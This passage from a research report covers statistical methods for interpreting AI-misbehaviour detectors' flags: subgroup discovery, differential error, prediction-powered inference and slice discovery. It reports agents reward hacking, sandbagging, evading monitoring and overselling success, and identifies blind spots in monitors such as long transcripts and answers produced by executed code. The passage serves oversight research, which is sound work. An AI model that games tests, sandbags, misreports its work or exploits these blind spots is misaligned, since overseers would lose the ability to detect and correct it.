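An explanation can agree almost perfectly with a model and still use different information. Rudin's example is again COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated its scores partly by using race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS may use them in a way the simple model could not represent. Race would then help the simple model imitate scores that COMPAS calculates without it. Similarly, "longer than two hours" could describe many of the flags in the agent log even if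 the detector receives only the transcript and not the run time. Rudin suggests calling such descriptions "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, a name that fits SplitSD4X's output well and would also fit S.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, because human experts also often justify a judgement in ways that don't match how they reached it. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the system improved accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. It also made the radiologists more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people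 predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

Hatherley and colleagues also list less favourable results. In one study, explanations made people and AI perform worse together, and in another, people trusted empty explanations about as much as genuine ones. So the benefit depends on the explanation and the task, and it has to be measured with the intended users. The radiologists' results can't replace the missing user test of SplitSD4X.

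*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) raises a more mathematical objection. It calls an explanation of a single decision informative if it rules out more of the ways the model might label a random sample of other records than the decision alone does. One type of explanation it studies is the *anchor*, a rule that covers the record in question and mostly other records with the same label, much like a subgroup description. The paper proves that anchors are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

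For example, suppose the detector gives the same label to 95% of the runs that match a rule. If the detector is complex enough, the other 5% could fall anywhere, including on whichever ten runs the team is about to check, so the rule excludes no combination of labels for those ten. It does make some combinations much less likely, but that doesn't count under the definition. Probabilities are enough for a team deciding which transcripts to read first, but not for someone who has to justify a particular decision. Günther and colleagues likewise see a bigger problem in legal and safety-critical uses than in exploring data or debugging code.

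### Other descriptions of the same runs

The same set of runs may have more than one good description. Bach (2025), in *Subgroup Discovery with Small and Alternative Feature Sets*, developed a way to search for another description of a subgroup that covers nearly the same records but uses different attributes. The user decides how many of the original attributes the new description must avoid.

For example, long deployments probably involve many tool calls. Suppose that "more than 200 tool calls AND writes to a live server" also covers 500 runs, 400 of which belong to S. Call this group A. There are two common ways to measure how similar S and A are:

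- *Hamming similarity* is the share of all records that are either in both groups or in neither. S and A disagree on 200 of the 10,000 runs, so it is 98%.
- *Jaccard similarity* is the number of records in both groups divided by the number in at least one, which gives 400 / 600, or 67%.

Hamming similarity overstates how closely descriptions of small groups match, because it counts the thousands of runs that neither description covers as agreement. Among 10,000 runs, two groups of 500 with no run in common would have a Hamming similarity of 90% but a Jaccard similarity of zero.

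Bach tested the search on 27 datasets, with at most three attributes per description and five alternatives for each subgroup. The first alternative was noticeably less similar to the original and had a lower WRAcc. Both similarity and WRAcc fell less after that, so several alternatives were often about equally good. Jaccard similarity was lower than Hamming similarity throughout. Beam search took an average of six seconds or less to find each alternative, even when the alternatives could not reuse any attribute. Bach's longer version, *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, notes that these were general benchmark datasets and calls for case studies in which experts interpret the alternatives.

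A team should therefore run such a search before treating run length as the reason for the flags in S. If the search finds A, the team can't tell from the 400 shared runs whether run length or tool calls matter more, so it has to look at the other 200. Suppose the detector flagged 10 of the 100 runs that are only in S and 4 of the 100 that are only in A. That favours the original description, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

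The team can also rerun a detector, which it cannot do with past incidents. It can remove routine tool calls from the long transcripts and see whether the flags disappear. The edited transcripts are artificial inputs, like SplitSD4X's neighbours, but a person can check that each one still looks like something an agent might have produced.

### Rules for experts to sort

A faithful summary can still list many patterns that nobody needs to act on. *Active Rule Mining for Multivariate Anomaly Detection in Radio Access Networks* (Isaac and Isaac, 2025) describes a detector at the telecoms company Ericsson that found more than 2,400 anomalies in two months of data from 3,000 mobile network cells, each with 20 performance measures. The detector gave no reasons, and checking every anomaly separately would have taken too long.

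The program compares each measure in an anomaly with a reference value, such as the median of the records that the detector did not flag, and classes it only as clearly higher, clearly lower or about the same. Anomalies with the same pattern across all 20 measures form one group. About 3.5 billion patterns are possible, but the anomalies fell into 126, or about 19 anomalies per pattern. An expert then looks at examples of each pattern and either assigns a response, splits the pattern into several rules, combines it with an earlier rule, or marks it as harmless.

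Two patterns show what the experts contribute. In both, failed handovers rise sharply, meaning that more phone connections don't pass properly from one cell to the next. In the first, data traffic falls at the same time, which suggests a fault such as interference or a bad configuration. In the second, traffic also rises, as it might during a football match, and the cell is behaving as expected under a heavy load. The detector correctly flags both as statistically unusual, but the operator needs to act on only the first.

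The program doesn't check how many ordinary records fit the same pattern, so this is not a subgroup search. Isaac and Isaac report that operators found the groups much easier to assess and that the method saved time and reduced errors, but give no measurements of either. Ericsson has filed for a patent on the method.

Once the rules are in use, the detector still runs first. An anomaly with a new pattern raises an alarm by default and goes to an expert later, while one whose pattern has been marked harmless raises no alarm. This could hide a real fault, because the patterns record the direction of each measure's deviation but not its size. If a bad configuration causes far too many failed handovers during a football match, all the measures may deviate in the same directions as in the harmless case. Experts can prevent this by adding conditions, such as how long the anomaly lasts. When experts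 are short of time, the system can also mark the most frequent patterns as harmless automatically, though Isaac and Isaac concede that this may not be the most effective option. The pattern of a fault that affects hundreds of cells would then be among the first marked harmless.

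## When a detector's flags stand in for real incidents

Ericsson's operators could tell a fault from a busy football match because they looked at examples. A team that searches for subgroups in the flags without reading the flagged runs has to assume that the detector's mistakes are spread evenly over the log. Evenly spread mistakes make the real patterns look weaker, but uneven ones can lead the search to return subgroups where nothing is wrong and miss subgroups with many real incidents.

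### Errors that are the same everywhere

The incident rate π is the share of runs that really are incidents. The *detection rate* d is the share of those incidents that the detector flags, and the *false-alarm rate* f is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Flags come from both kinds of run, so

flag rate = dπ + f(1 − π) = f + (d − f)π

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs in the agent log are incidents, and the detector flags 80 of them along with 320 of the 9,900 harmless runs. Then π is 1%, d is 80%, f is about 3.2%, and the overall flag rate is 4%, as before.

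Now take a subgroup with incident rate πₛ, and assume that d and f are the same inside it as in the whole log. Subtracting one flag rate from the other cancels the f at the front:

subgroup flag rate − overall flag rate = (d − f)(πₛ − π)

Every gap and every WRAcc score shrinks by the same factor, about 0.77 here, so on average, ranking subgroups by flags gives the same order as ranking them by incidents. Lift also keeps its order, but it shrinks much more. A group with five times the overall incident rate has only about 1.8 times the overall flag rate, because false alarms add to both flag rates. All this requires d to be greater than f. If they are equal, the flags contain no information about incidents, and if d is lower, the ranking is reversed.

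The guarantee applies to averages, but the counts in a real log also vary by chance. Suppose a group of 500 runs has an incident rate of 5%, or 25 incidents. The overall incident rate would predict five, so the excess is nine standard deviations. The detector would flag about 35 of those runs, compared with 20 at the overall flag rate, an excess of only 3.5 standard deviations. The team would need about 6.6 times as many runs for the flags to be as convincing as confirmed incidents.

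A team can often trade misses against false alarms by changing the score at which the detector raises a flag. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 labelled examples and found a similar trade-off between models. The models that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms.

When incidents are rare, false alarms harm a pattern search more than misses do. Suppose a stricter detector setting has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It misses twice as many incidents as the original setting, but its flags are about as informative as the original flags would be in a log twice the size. A looser setting, with rates of 95% and 10%, catches nearly all incidents but would need a log twice the size to be as informative as the original. So the best setting for catching incidents is probably not the best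 one for finding what they have in common.

If the errors really are uniform, the team can also work backwards from flags to incidents:

πₛ = (subgroup flag rate − f) / (d − f)

For S, this gives (0.12 − 0.032) / 0.768, or 11.4%. Of the 100 incidents in the log, 57 would be long deployments, and the company should look at its deployment permissions immediately.

### A pattern made of false alarms

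The same flags can arise when long deployments are no more dangerous than other runs. Suppose 1% of runs are incidents both inside and outside S, and the detector catches 80% of the incidents in each group.

| Group | Runs | Incidents | Incidents flagged | False alarms | Flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 500 | 5 | 4 | 56 | 60 | 12% |
| All other runs | 9,500 | 95 | 76 | 264 | 340 | 3.6% |
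| Whole log | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 320 | 400 | 4% |

Only the false-alarm rate differs between S and the other runs. The detector flags 56 of the 495 harmless runs in S (11.3%) and 264 of the 9,405 elsewhere (2.8%). A difference in detection or false-alarm rates between subgroups is called *differential error*, and here it accounts for the whole excess in S. The detector still classifies 96.6% of all runs correctly, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference.

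Run length is a likely cause of a fourfold difference in false alarms. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that standard monitors rated harmless transcripts as more suspicious than malicious ones once the transcripts were artificially lengthened past 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

Company security teams also get large, easily described groups of alerts that are mostly false. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), security alerts related to AI use rose by 685% between February and June 2026. About 94% were noise and 6% were genuine risks. A subgroup search on those alerts might well return "AI-related AND after February", and anyone who treated alerts as attacks would conclude that there was a wave of attacks. The figures don't show whether AI-related alerts are noisier than other alerts, because they don't include the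 share of noise among the others.

### Incidents that leave no trace in the flags

Differential error can also hide a real pattern. Suppose another 500 runs, group C, contain 50 incidents. The detector flags ten of them and raises ten false alarms among the other 450 runs. That makes 20 flags, or 4%, the same as the overall rate. With no gap between the two rates, C scores zero by WRAcc and its variants.

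If the incident rate is 1% in the rest of the log, C contains 50 of the 145 incidents, more than a third of them, in a twentieth of the runs. With the true labels as the target, C's WRAcc would be 0.0043, slightly higher than S's WRAcc of 0.004 with flags as the target.

The detection rate in C is 20%, compared with 80% elsewhere, and there is evidence that real monitors have similar weak spots. METR (2025) built a dataset called MALT from 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and used the human-reviewed part to test monitors. The behaviours it covers include *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and *sandbagging*, in which it deliberately does worse than it could. Access to the agent's written reasoning made little difference to catching reward hacking, because the cheating shows up in the code, but it was crucial for catching sandbagging.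 If a company logs the reasoning of some models and not others, its monitor will probably miss more sandbagging in the models without logged reasoning, and comparing flag rates will make those models look better than they are.

In its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR used language models to help read about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Such a reviewer would likely miss incidents where the agent gives a plausible excuse, and those incidents may well be concentrated in certain kinds of task.

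### Why a larger log does not help

With ten times as many runs, S would have about 600 flags in 5,000 runs and C about 200 in 5,000. The team would know both flag rates more precisely and be more confident in both wrong conclusions. A stricter significance test wouldn't help, because the flag rate in S really is unusual, so S would still pass. A holdout or a log from a later month wouldn't help either, because its flags come from the same detector.

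*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random labelling errors mostly weaken the associations an analyst measures, while systematic errors push the results in a particular direction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a result by Ludwig and colleagues that if labelling errors are correlated with the attributes under study, the estimates are *inconsistent*, meaning that they don't approach the truth however much data the analyst collects. This is true even if the average error is small or the labels are 95% accurate.

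### What the flagged runs can reveal

Reviewers can check the flags by reading the flagged runs. Suppose they read all 400 and judge every one correctly. They find that 4 of the 60 flags in S are real, compared with 76 of the 340 elsewhere. Real incidents then make up 0.8% of runs both in S and elsewhere, so the excess in S disappears.

Reading flags works less well for C. The reviewers will confirm ten incidents there, or 2% of its runs, so C now stands out a little from the 0.8% elsewhere. But they can't tell from the 20 transcripts they have read that 40 more incidents exist, because an incident rate of 2.5% with a detection rate of 80% would also produce ten confirmed incidents. If the detector had caught only four of the 50, C's confirmed rate would have been 0.8%, and C would not have stood out.

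Someone has to read unflagged runs to find out what a detector misses. METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, and people checked each one. Another 8,229 runs looked harmless and were labelled that way, but nobody reviewed them thoroughly. METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong, which would mean about 490 runs contain some behaviour that the labels should have recorded.

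Planting known cases is another way to test for misses. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for agents that reach the right answer without doing the work. For two of the models tested, people checked every run that the detector had judged to be cheating and confirmed all 63 verdicts. The researchers then inserted the correct answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 when the answer had no source in the run, but only 2 of 45 when executed code had written the answer. So it reliably catches one form of the behaviour, but an agent whose script simply prints a made-up answer might well go undetected. Checking only the flagged runs could not have revealed this. Planted cases, however, only measure detection of the kinds of incident that someone thought to plant.

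Some runs may also have no verdict. In the same evaluation, counting those runs as clean gave Gemini a cheating rate of 25.8%, while leaving them out gave 36.2%. They are unlikely to be a random selection, so the rate could be anywhere from 25.8% to 54.6%. An incident team that fills such gaps with "no flag" adds another source of differential error.

### Searching for the detector's mistakes

If people have labelled enough runs, the team can search for differential error directly. *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) presents a program for this, H-DivExplorer. To find false alarms, it gives each harmless record a 1 if the model flagged it and a 0 if not, and ignores the real positives. The average is the false-alarm rate. To search for misses, it would ignore the harmless records instead. A subgroup's *divergence* is its rate minus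 the rate in the whole dataset, and the program calculates this for every description it considers that has enough support.

Their example is COMPAS, the score that Rudin also discusses. A false alarm here is a high-risk score for a defendant who did not reoffend.

| Defendants | Share of all | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 8.8% |
| Under 27 | 31% | 15.5% |
| More than 3 earlier offences | 29% | 21.9% |
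| More than 8 earlier offences | 11% | 38.4% |
| Under 27 AND more than 3 earlier offences | 5% | 37.7% |

The table also shows why the cut points matter. With a fixed cut at eight offences, a search with a minimum support of 5% could not select young defendants with many offences, because only 1% of defendants are under 27 and have more than eight. H-DivExplorer builds a small tree of cut points for each numeric attribute and keeps every level, so it can use "more than 8" alone and "more than 3" in combination with age.

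The COMPAS data record what happened to every defendant, but an incident team has to do work to get each label. If it labels 1,000 randomly chosen runs, about 50 will be in S. Five or six of those will be false alarms, compared with fewer than two at the overall rate, so a search has a difference to find.

Misses are much harder to study because there are so few incidents. The 1,000 labels would include about five incidents from C, one of them flagged, and about ten from elsewhere, eight of them flagged. Even for a group chosen in advance, a detection rate that low would arise by chance about one time in 20. A search through thousands of descriptions could not distinguish C from groups whose detection rates were low only by chance.

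### Labels from a random sample

Checking a subgroup that a search has already found takes less work. Suppose the team draws 200 runs from S at random, flagged or not, and people label them. The detector flagged 24 of these runs, including the only two incidents.

The human labels alone give an incident rate of 2/200, or 1%, with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 200), or 0.7 percentage points. That standard error is rough because it is based on only two incidents, but an exact 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. This easily rules out the 11.4% the team would have calculated by assuming uniform errors, but it doesn't establish that S is as safe as the rest of the log. The team would need more than 2,000 labels in each group to reliably distinguish a 2% incident rate from a 1% rate, and S has only 500 runs.

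The team might hope to get more out of its 200 labels by also using the detector's flags on the other 300 runs. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way of doing this. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) traces it to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. In its basic form, the estimate is

flag rate in all of S + average of (label − flag) in the sample

where the label and the flag are each 1 or 0. For S this gives 12% + (2 − 24)/200, which is 12% − 11% = 1%. The second term measures the detector's average error in S and removes it. This works however bad the detector is, because the sample is random.

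In this case, however, the flags make the estimate worse. The difference between label and flag is −1 for the 22 false alarms and 0 for the other 178 runs, which leads to a standard error of 2.2 points, three times that of the human labels alone. The team would need ten times as many labels to make up for having used the flags. (Because the team has labelled 200 of the 500 runs, both standard errors would be nearly a quarter smaller if it only wanted the rate in this particular log.)

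The basic correction loses precision here because it requires estimating an 11-point error to arrive at a 1% rate. With a better detector, the correction would improve precision. Suppose people label 200 runs from a large group and find 20 incidents, and the detector flags 18 of those incidents plus two harmless runs. The standard error is then 2.1 points with the human labels alone and 1.0 with the correction. Matching that improvement without the detector would take more than four times as many labels.

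Tuned versions let the data determine how much weight the flags get. They multiply every flag by a number λ:

λ × flag rate in all of S + average of (label − λ × flag) in the sample

With λ = 1 this is the basic correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the detector. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the second term subtracts what the first term adds. The λ with the lowest standard error is the covariance of labels and flags divided by the variance of the flags. For S that is 0.0088 / 0.1056, or about 0.08, which gives a standard error of 0.68 points instead of 0.70. Tuning λ avoids the loss, but the flags still contribute almost nothing, and with only two incidents in the sample the team can't determine λ very accurately.

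The detector's scores may be more useful than its flags. *Beyond Hard Labels* reports that how efficiently an analyst can correct for a language model's labeling errors depends on whether the analyst keeps the model's full probabilities or only its top answer.

The sample can give runs different chances of selection. *Design-based supervised learning* (DSL), developed by Egami and colleagues, requires only that the analyst knows each record's probability of selection and that none of these probabilities is too close to zero. A team could label all 400 flagged runs and a random 600 of the 9,600 others, so that each unflagged run in the sample represents 16. About 30 of the 600 would come from C, and they would include 2.5 missed incidents on average. Multiplying 2.5 by 16 gives the 40 that the detector missed. The estimate is unbiased but rough, because a single sample could easily contain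 one missed incident or five. Reviewing only the flags breaks DSL's condition because it gives every missed incident a selection probability of zero.

### Two thousand comparisons with model labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and had 18 language models do them with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions.

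A subgroup search makes the same kind of comparison, but with flags instead of model labels. Baumann and colleagues use "hacking" in the statistical sense, to mean any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intentional or not.

| Labels from | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
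| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column is a share of the hypotheses that showed no significant difference under the human labels, and the next two are shares of those that did. The overall risk is half the sum of the three. Some of the false effects may be real differences that narrowly missed significance under the human labels, since the rate of false effects approached 70% where the p-values from those labels were just above 0.05. But errors were still common far from that threshold.

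Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50% even though the labels had an F1 score of 0.93. Baumann and colleagues also took correct labels and changed some at random until they were as inaccurate as a model's. For several models and tasks, the model's own errors raised the risk more than the random errors did. We would expect this if the model's errors differed between the groups being compared, but the study didn't measure the error rates in each group.

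Researchers could also get the result they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A team that keeps rewording its detector's instructions until a pattern appears would run the same risk, so it should settle the instructions before the search or report the results for every version it tried.

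Human labels were the best protection against false effects. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the null hypotheses tested as significant, compared with 30% to 38% when the researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. Baumann and colleagues describe this as 100 human labels outperforming 100,000 model labels. No task used more than 10,000 texts, so the 100,000 is figurative, but more texts would not have removed the bias.

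A low rate of false effects is easy to achieve. Even random labels had a rate of only 8%, because analyses using them rarely detected any effect. Confidence-driven inference, a tuned correction method, reduced the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it substantially. But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points over uncorrected combinations. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best trade-off between the two kinds of error, with an overall risk of about 20%. In theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the human labels alone. It may have done worse because the method has to learn the tuning from the same small sample.

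The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably label more accurately. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family reduced the overall risk by only five points.

### False alarms from AI auditors

When METR released MALT in October 2025, its best monitors for agent transcripts caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs.

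A 5% false-alarm rate still produces many false alarms when most runs are harmless. METR cautions that MALT can't show how common misbehaviour is, because of how METR collected the runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives realistic rates from 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severe overselling of success in about 2%. Those figures also come from model judges, so they are subject to the same kind of error.

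If 2% of 10,000 runs contain incidents, an auditor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs would find 160 incidents and raise 490 false alarms, or about three for every incident found. If only 1% of runs contain incidents, it would raise about six false alarms for each one found. Even if it caught every incident, there would still be about two and a half false alarms per incident at the 2% rate. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where a team must catch nearly everything, but are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is on average.

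The second half of that conclusion depends on knowing the auditor's error rates for the runs in question. Suppose the true incident rate is 1%, the detection rate is 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 5% on MALT but 4% on the company's own runs. The auditor flags 4.8% of the company's runs. If the team corrects this figure using the 5% from MALT, the one-point difference in false-alarm rates produces an impossible incident rate of −0.3%.

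MALT's sandbagging cases also come from models that METR told to sabotage their work, and METR then edited the instructions out of the reasoning. METR notes that these examples are often obvious, so the detection rate for subtler sabotage could be lower. For a subgroup such as S, the team needs error rates specifically for long deployments, and it can only get them by labelling some of its own long deployments.

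## When a language model writes the descriptions or the hypotheses

Human labels can correct the target, but the descriptions are still limited to the attributes in the table. If most incidents happen after a user tells the agent to hurry, a search can't find that pattern unless some column records the request.

Researchers have tried three ways around this limit. A language model can read every record and write new columns. A program can group a model's errors by what happens inside the model and describe the groups afterward. Or a language model can propose hypotheses in ordinary sentences and then check them against all the records.

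### Columns written by a language model

*Learning to structure data from user-generated thematic corpora* (2026) describes a way to find useful columns. A language model reads each document and names the attributes it finds in its own words. The program ranks the attributes by how many documents have them. The model then merges those that mean the same thing, so in an agent log "dodges questions" and "evasive" would become one column. The merging step leaves out attributes found in too few documents, which saves computation. In an incident log, this might also remove the attribute that matters, since it could be as rare as subgroup B, which covers 50 of 10,000 runs.

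Ordinary subgroup discovery can then search the new columns, and its guarantees about optimal scores still hold for the table as it stands. But a value such as "evasive = yes" is a model's opinion of a transcript rather than a measurement like run time. If the model's errors are random, they mostly hide real patterns, as random errors in the flags do.

### One misreading in two columns

Mistakes can also create a pattern when one model supplies both the attribute and the flag. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 runs have garbled logs. None of these runs was evasive or an incident, but the model marks all 200 as evasive and flags them as incidents. Of the other 9,800 runs, it marks 5% as evasive and flags 200. The two labels are unrelated in these runs, so about ten get both by chance.

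| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked evasive | 210 | 480 | 690 | 30% |
| Not marked evasive | 190 | 9,120 | 9,310 | 2% |
| All runs | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 | 4% |

"Evasive" has a WRAcc of 0.018, more than four times the score of S, and would rank first. Yet among the readable logs, the model flagged 2% of the evasive runs and 2% of all runs. If its verdicts on the readable logs are all correct, each column is 98% accurate.

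As with the false alarms in S, a significance test and a random holdout would both accept this subgroup.

Epidemiologists call this *dependent misclassification*, meaning that the chance of getting one variable wrong depends on whether the other is right. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* gives an example that closely resembles the garbled logs. Researchers take both the exposure and the outcome from medical records, and some patients' records contain very little. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* points out that the common rule of thumb that evenly spread errors only weaken an association requires further conditions, including independent errors.

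*Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of classification errors inflating a correlation in real data. Children wore recorders, and software assigned each stretch of speech to the child wearing the recorder, another child, a woman or a man. In 6,638 15-second clips, human annotators found no correlation between how often the wearer and other children spoke (−0.01). Voice Type Classifier gave a correlation of 0.39, and another program, LENA, gave 0.07. If a program credits some of one child's speech to another, both counts rise in any clip where that child talks a lot. The two columns in the invented garbled-log example have a correlation of 0.37, so that example is not extreme.

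Asking the model about each attribute separately may help. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), language models graded school essays on several criteria. When a model gave all its scores in one call, the scores showed *halo*, in which a general impression of the essay influences each score. In a test of six cheaper models, using a separate call for each criterion cut the median leftover correlation between scores from 0.31 to 0.16. Whether the models show more halo than trained human graders remains open. Separate calls would not help with a garbled log, because each call would read the same log.

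Using a second model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the judgments of language models from three companies and two classifier-like "decision models" with human labels on the same material. Where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. The judges also all answered the same question, whereas "evasive" and "incident" are different questions, so this is only indirect evidence about the agent log. Still, it suggests that a detector and an attribute writer from different companies could misjudge the same transcripts.

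It is safer to take the two columns from different kinds of source. *Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, a Swiss survey study, used self-reports for both exposure and outcome, and acknowledges that separate sources would have strongly reduced the risk of dependent errors. An incident team can combine the detector's flags with logged facts such as run time, or model-written attributes with incidents that people have confirmed. If people labelled a random sample of runs, the garbled runs in it would no longer be falsely flagged, and the excess among "evasive" runs would disappear, even though the "evasive" column would still be wrong.

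### Groups found inside a model

In machine learning, a *slice* is a subset of the data, and *slice discovery* is the search for slices where a model makes unusually many errors. Two well-known methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. They then cluster the images, taking the model's errors into account. These methods don't need a table of attributes, but they output groups of images without descriptions, so someone still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

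Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to using a separate language model for that step, because its explanation has no connection to how the failing model reached its answers. They work instead with *concept bottleneck models*. Such a model first estimates the probability of concepts that people can name, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photo of a skin lesion, and then predicts the diagnosis from these estimates alone. CB-SLICE takes the cases the model got wrong and proceeds in three steps:

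1. Find the concepts that matter most to the errors. The program sets each concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the final prediction changes.
2. Cluster the errors by the model's estimates for those concepts. Extra terms in the clustering encourage the members of a group to share both their true concept values and the model's predicted ones.
3. Name each group after the concepts that, when changed, do most to move its members out of the group.

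The score in the first step is

(1 − c) × KL(prediction if absent ‖ original prediction) + c × KL(prediction if present ‖ original prediction)

where c is the model's estimated probability that the concept is present and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This favours concepts the model is unsure about. If the model is 99% sure of a concept that is really absent, the change that would correct it has a weight of only 1%, so the score can miss a confident mistake.

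Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods did. But few incident teams could use it as it stands, because it requires the model under study to be a concept bottleneck model trained with labels for every concept. The vocabulary is again fixed, this time by the list of concepts. Because the method clusters only errors, a group's keywords describe what those errors share, and cases with those features may not be the ones where errors are most common.

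A person can also help decide which examples belong to a group, or slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a small classifier learns to recognise members of a slice from the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1. An annotator repeatedly labels the example whose classification is least certain. In tests on online comments from a toxicity dataset, a few hundred labels were enough for slices such as comments that mention women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder to learn.

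The best result for "disagree" was 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504. This is difficult to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of comments in the slice. If the share were one in five, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%. They also picked the best test result from each set-up, which biases the figures upward. People had defined all the slices beforehand, so the experiment shows how few labels a classifier needs to learn a known group, which is easier than discovering one.

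### What people make of such groups

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions. They trained a model to detect objects in photos and collected 20 slices each from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that drew errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, with up to 20 photos per slice, and described where they thought the model did badly. This produced 180 hypotheses, three per slice.

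The researchers then looked for other photos that matched each description, and found enough to test 136 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photos was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

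Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The students found the algorithms' slices easier to describe, but their hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the description fitted most of the photos. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. All three students gave the same description for only 25% of those slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

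The algorithms tend to select errors, which may explain why neat slices can mislead. Suppose a model misses the giraffe in 10% of all giraffe photos, and also in 10% of the 1,000 photos where the giraffe is behind a fence. An algorithm could pick 20 of the fence photos the model got wrong, and anyone who looked at them would think the fences caused the errors. A subgroup defined by "fence = yes" must contain all 1,000 photos, including the 900 the model got right, so its error rate would be the same 10% and show that fences make no difference.

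*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes a similar argument and presents a tool that searches for every record matching a criterion stated in words. This adds back the missing successes, provided the tool detects a fence when one is present.

Later user studies have mostly measured other things. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners rated the coherence, coverage and usefulness of slices, but the coherence result above shows why such ratings can't replace checking whether the hypotheses are true. *Divisi* tested an interactive tool and concluded that people understand a dataset better when they can combine rules from an algorithm with their own ideas. Johnson and colleagues had suggested something similar, since several of their students wanted to look up more photos to test their description.

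### Hypotheses in sentences

A language model can also write the hypothesis. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) does this to find out how a change to a model has altered its behaviour. A "hypothesizer" typically reads 20 pairs of responses, one from each version of the model, and writes a sentence about how they differ. A second program then scores held-out responses that aren't labelled by version. A hypothesis passes if the two versions' scores differ significantly after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

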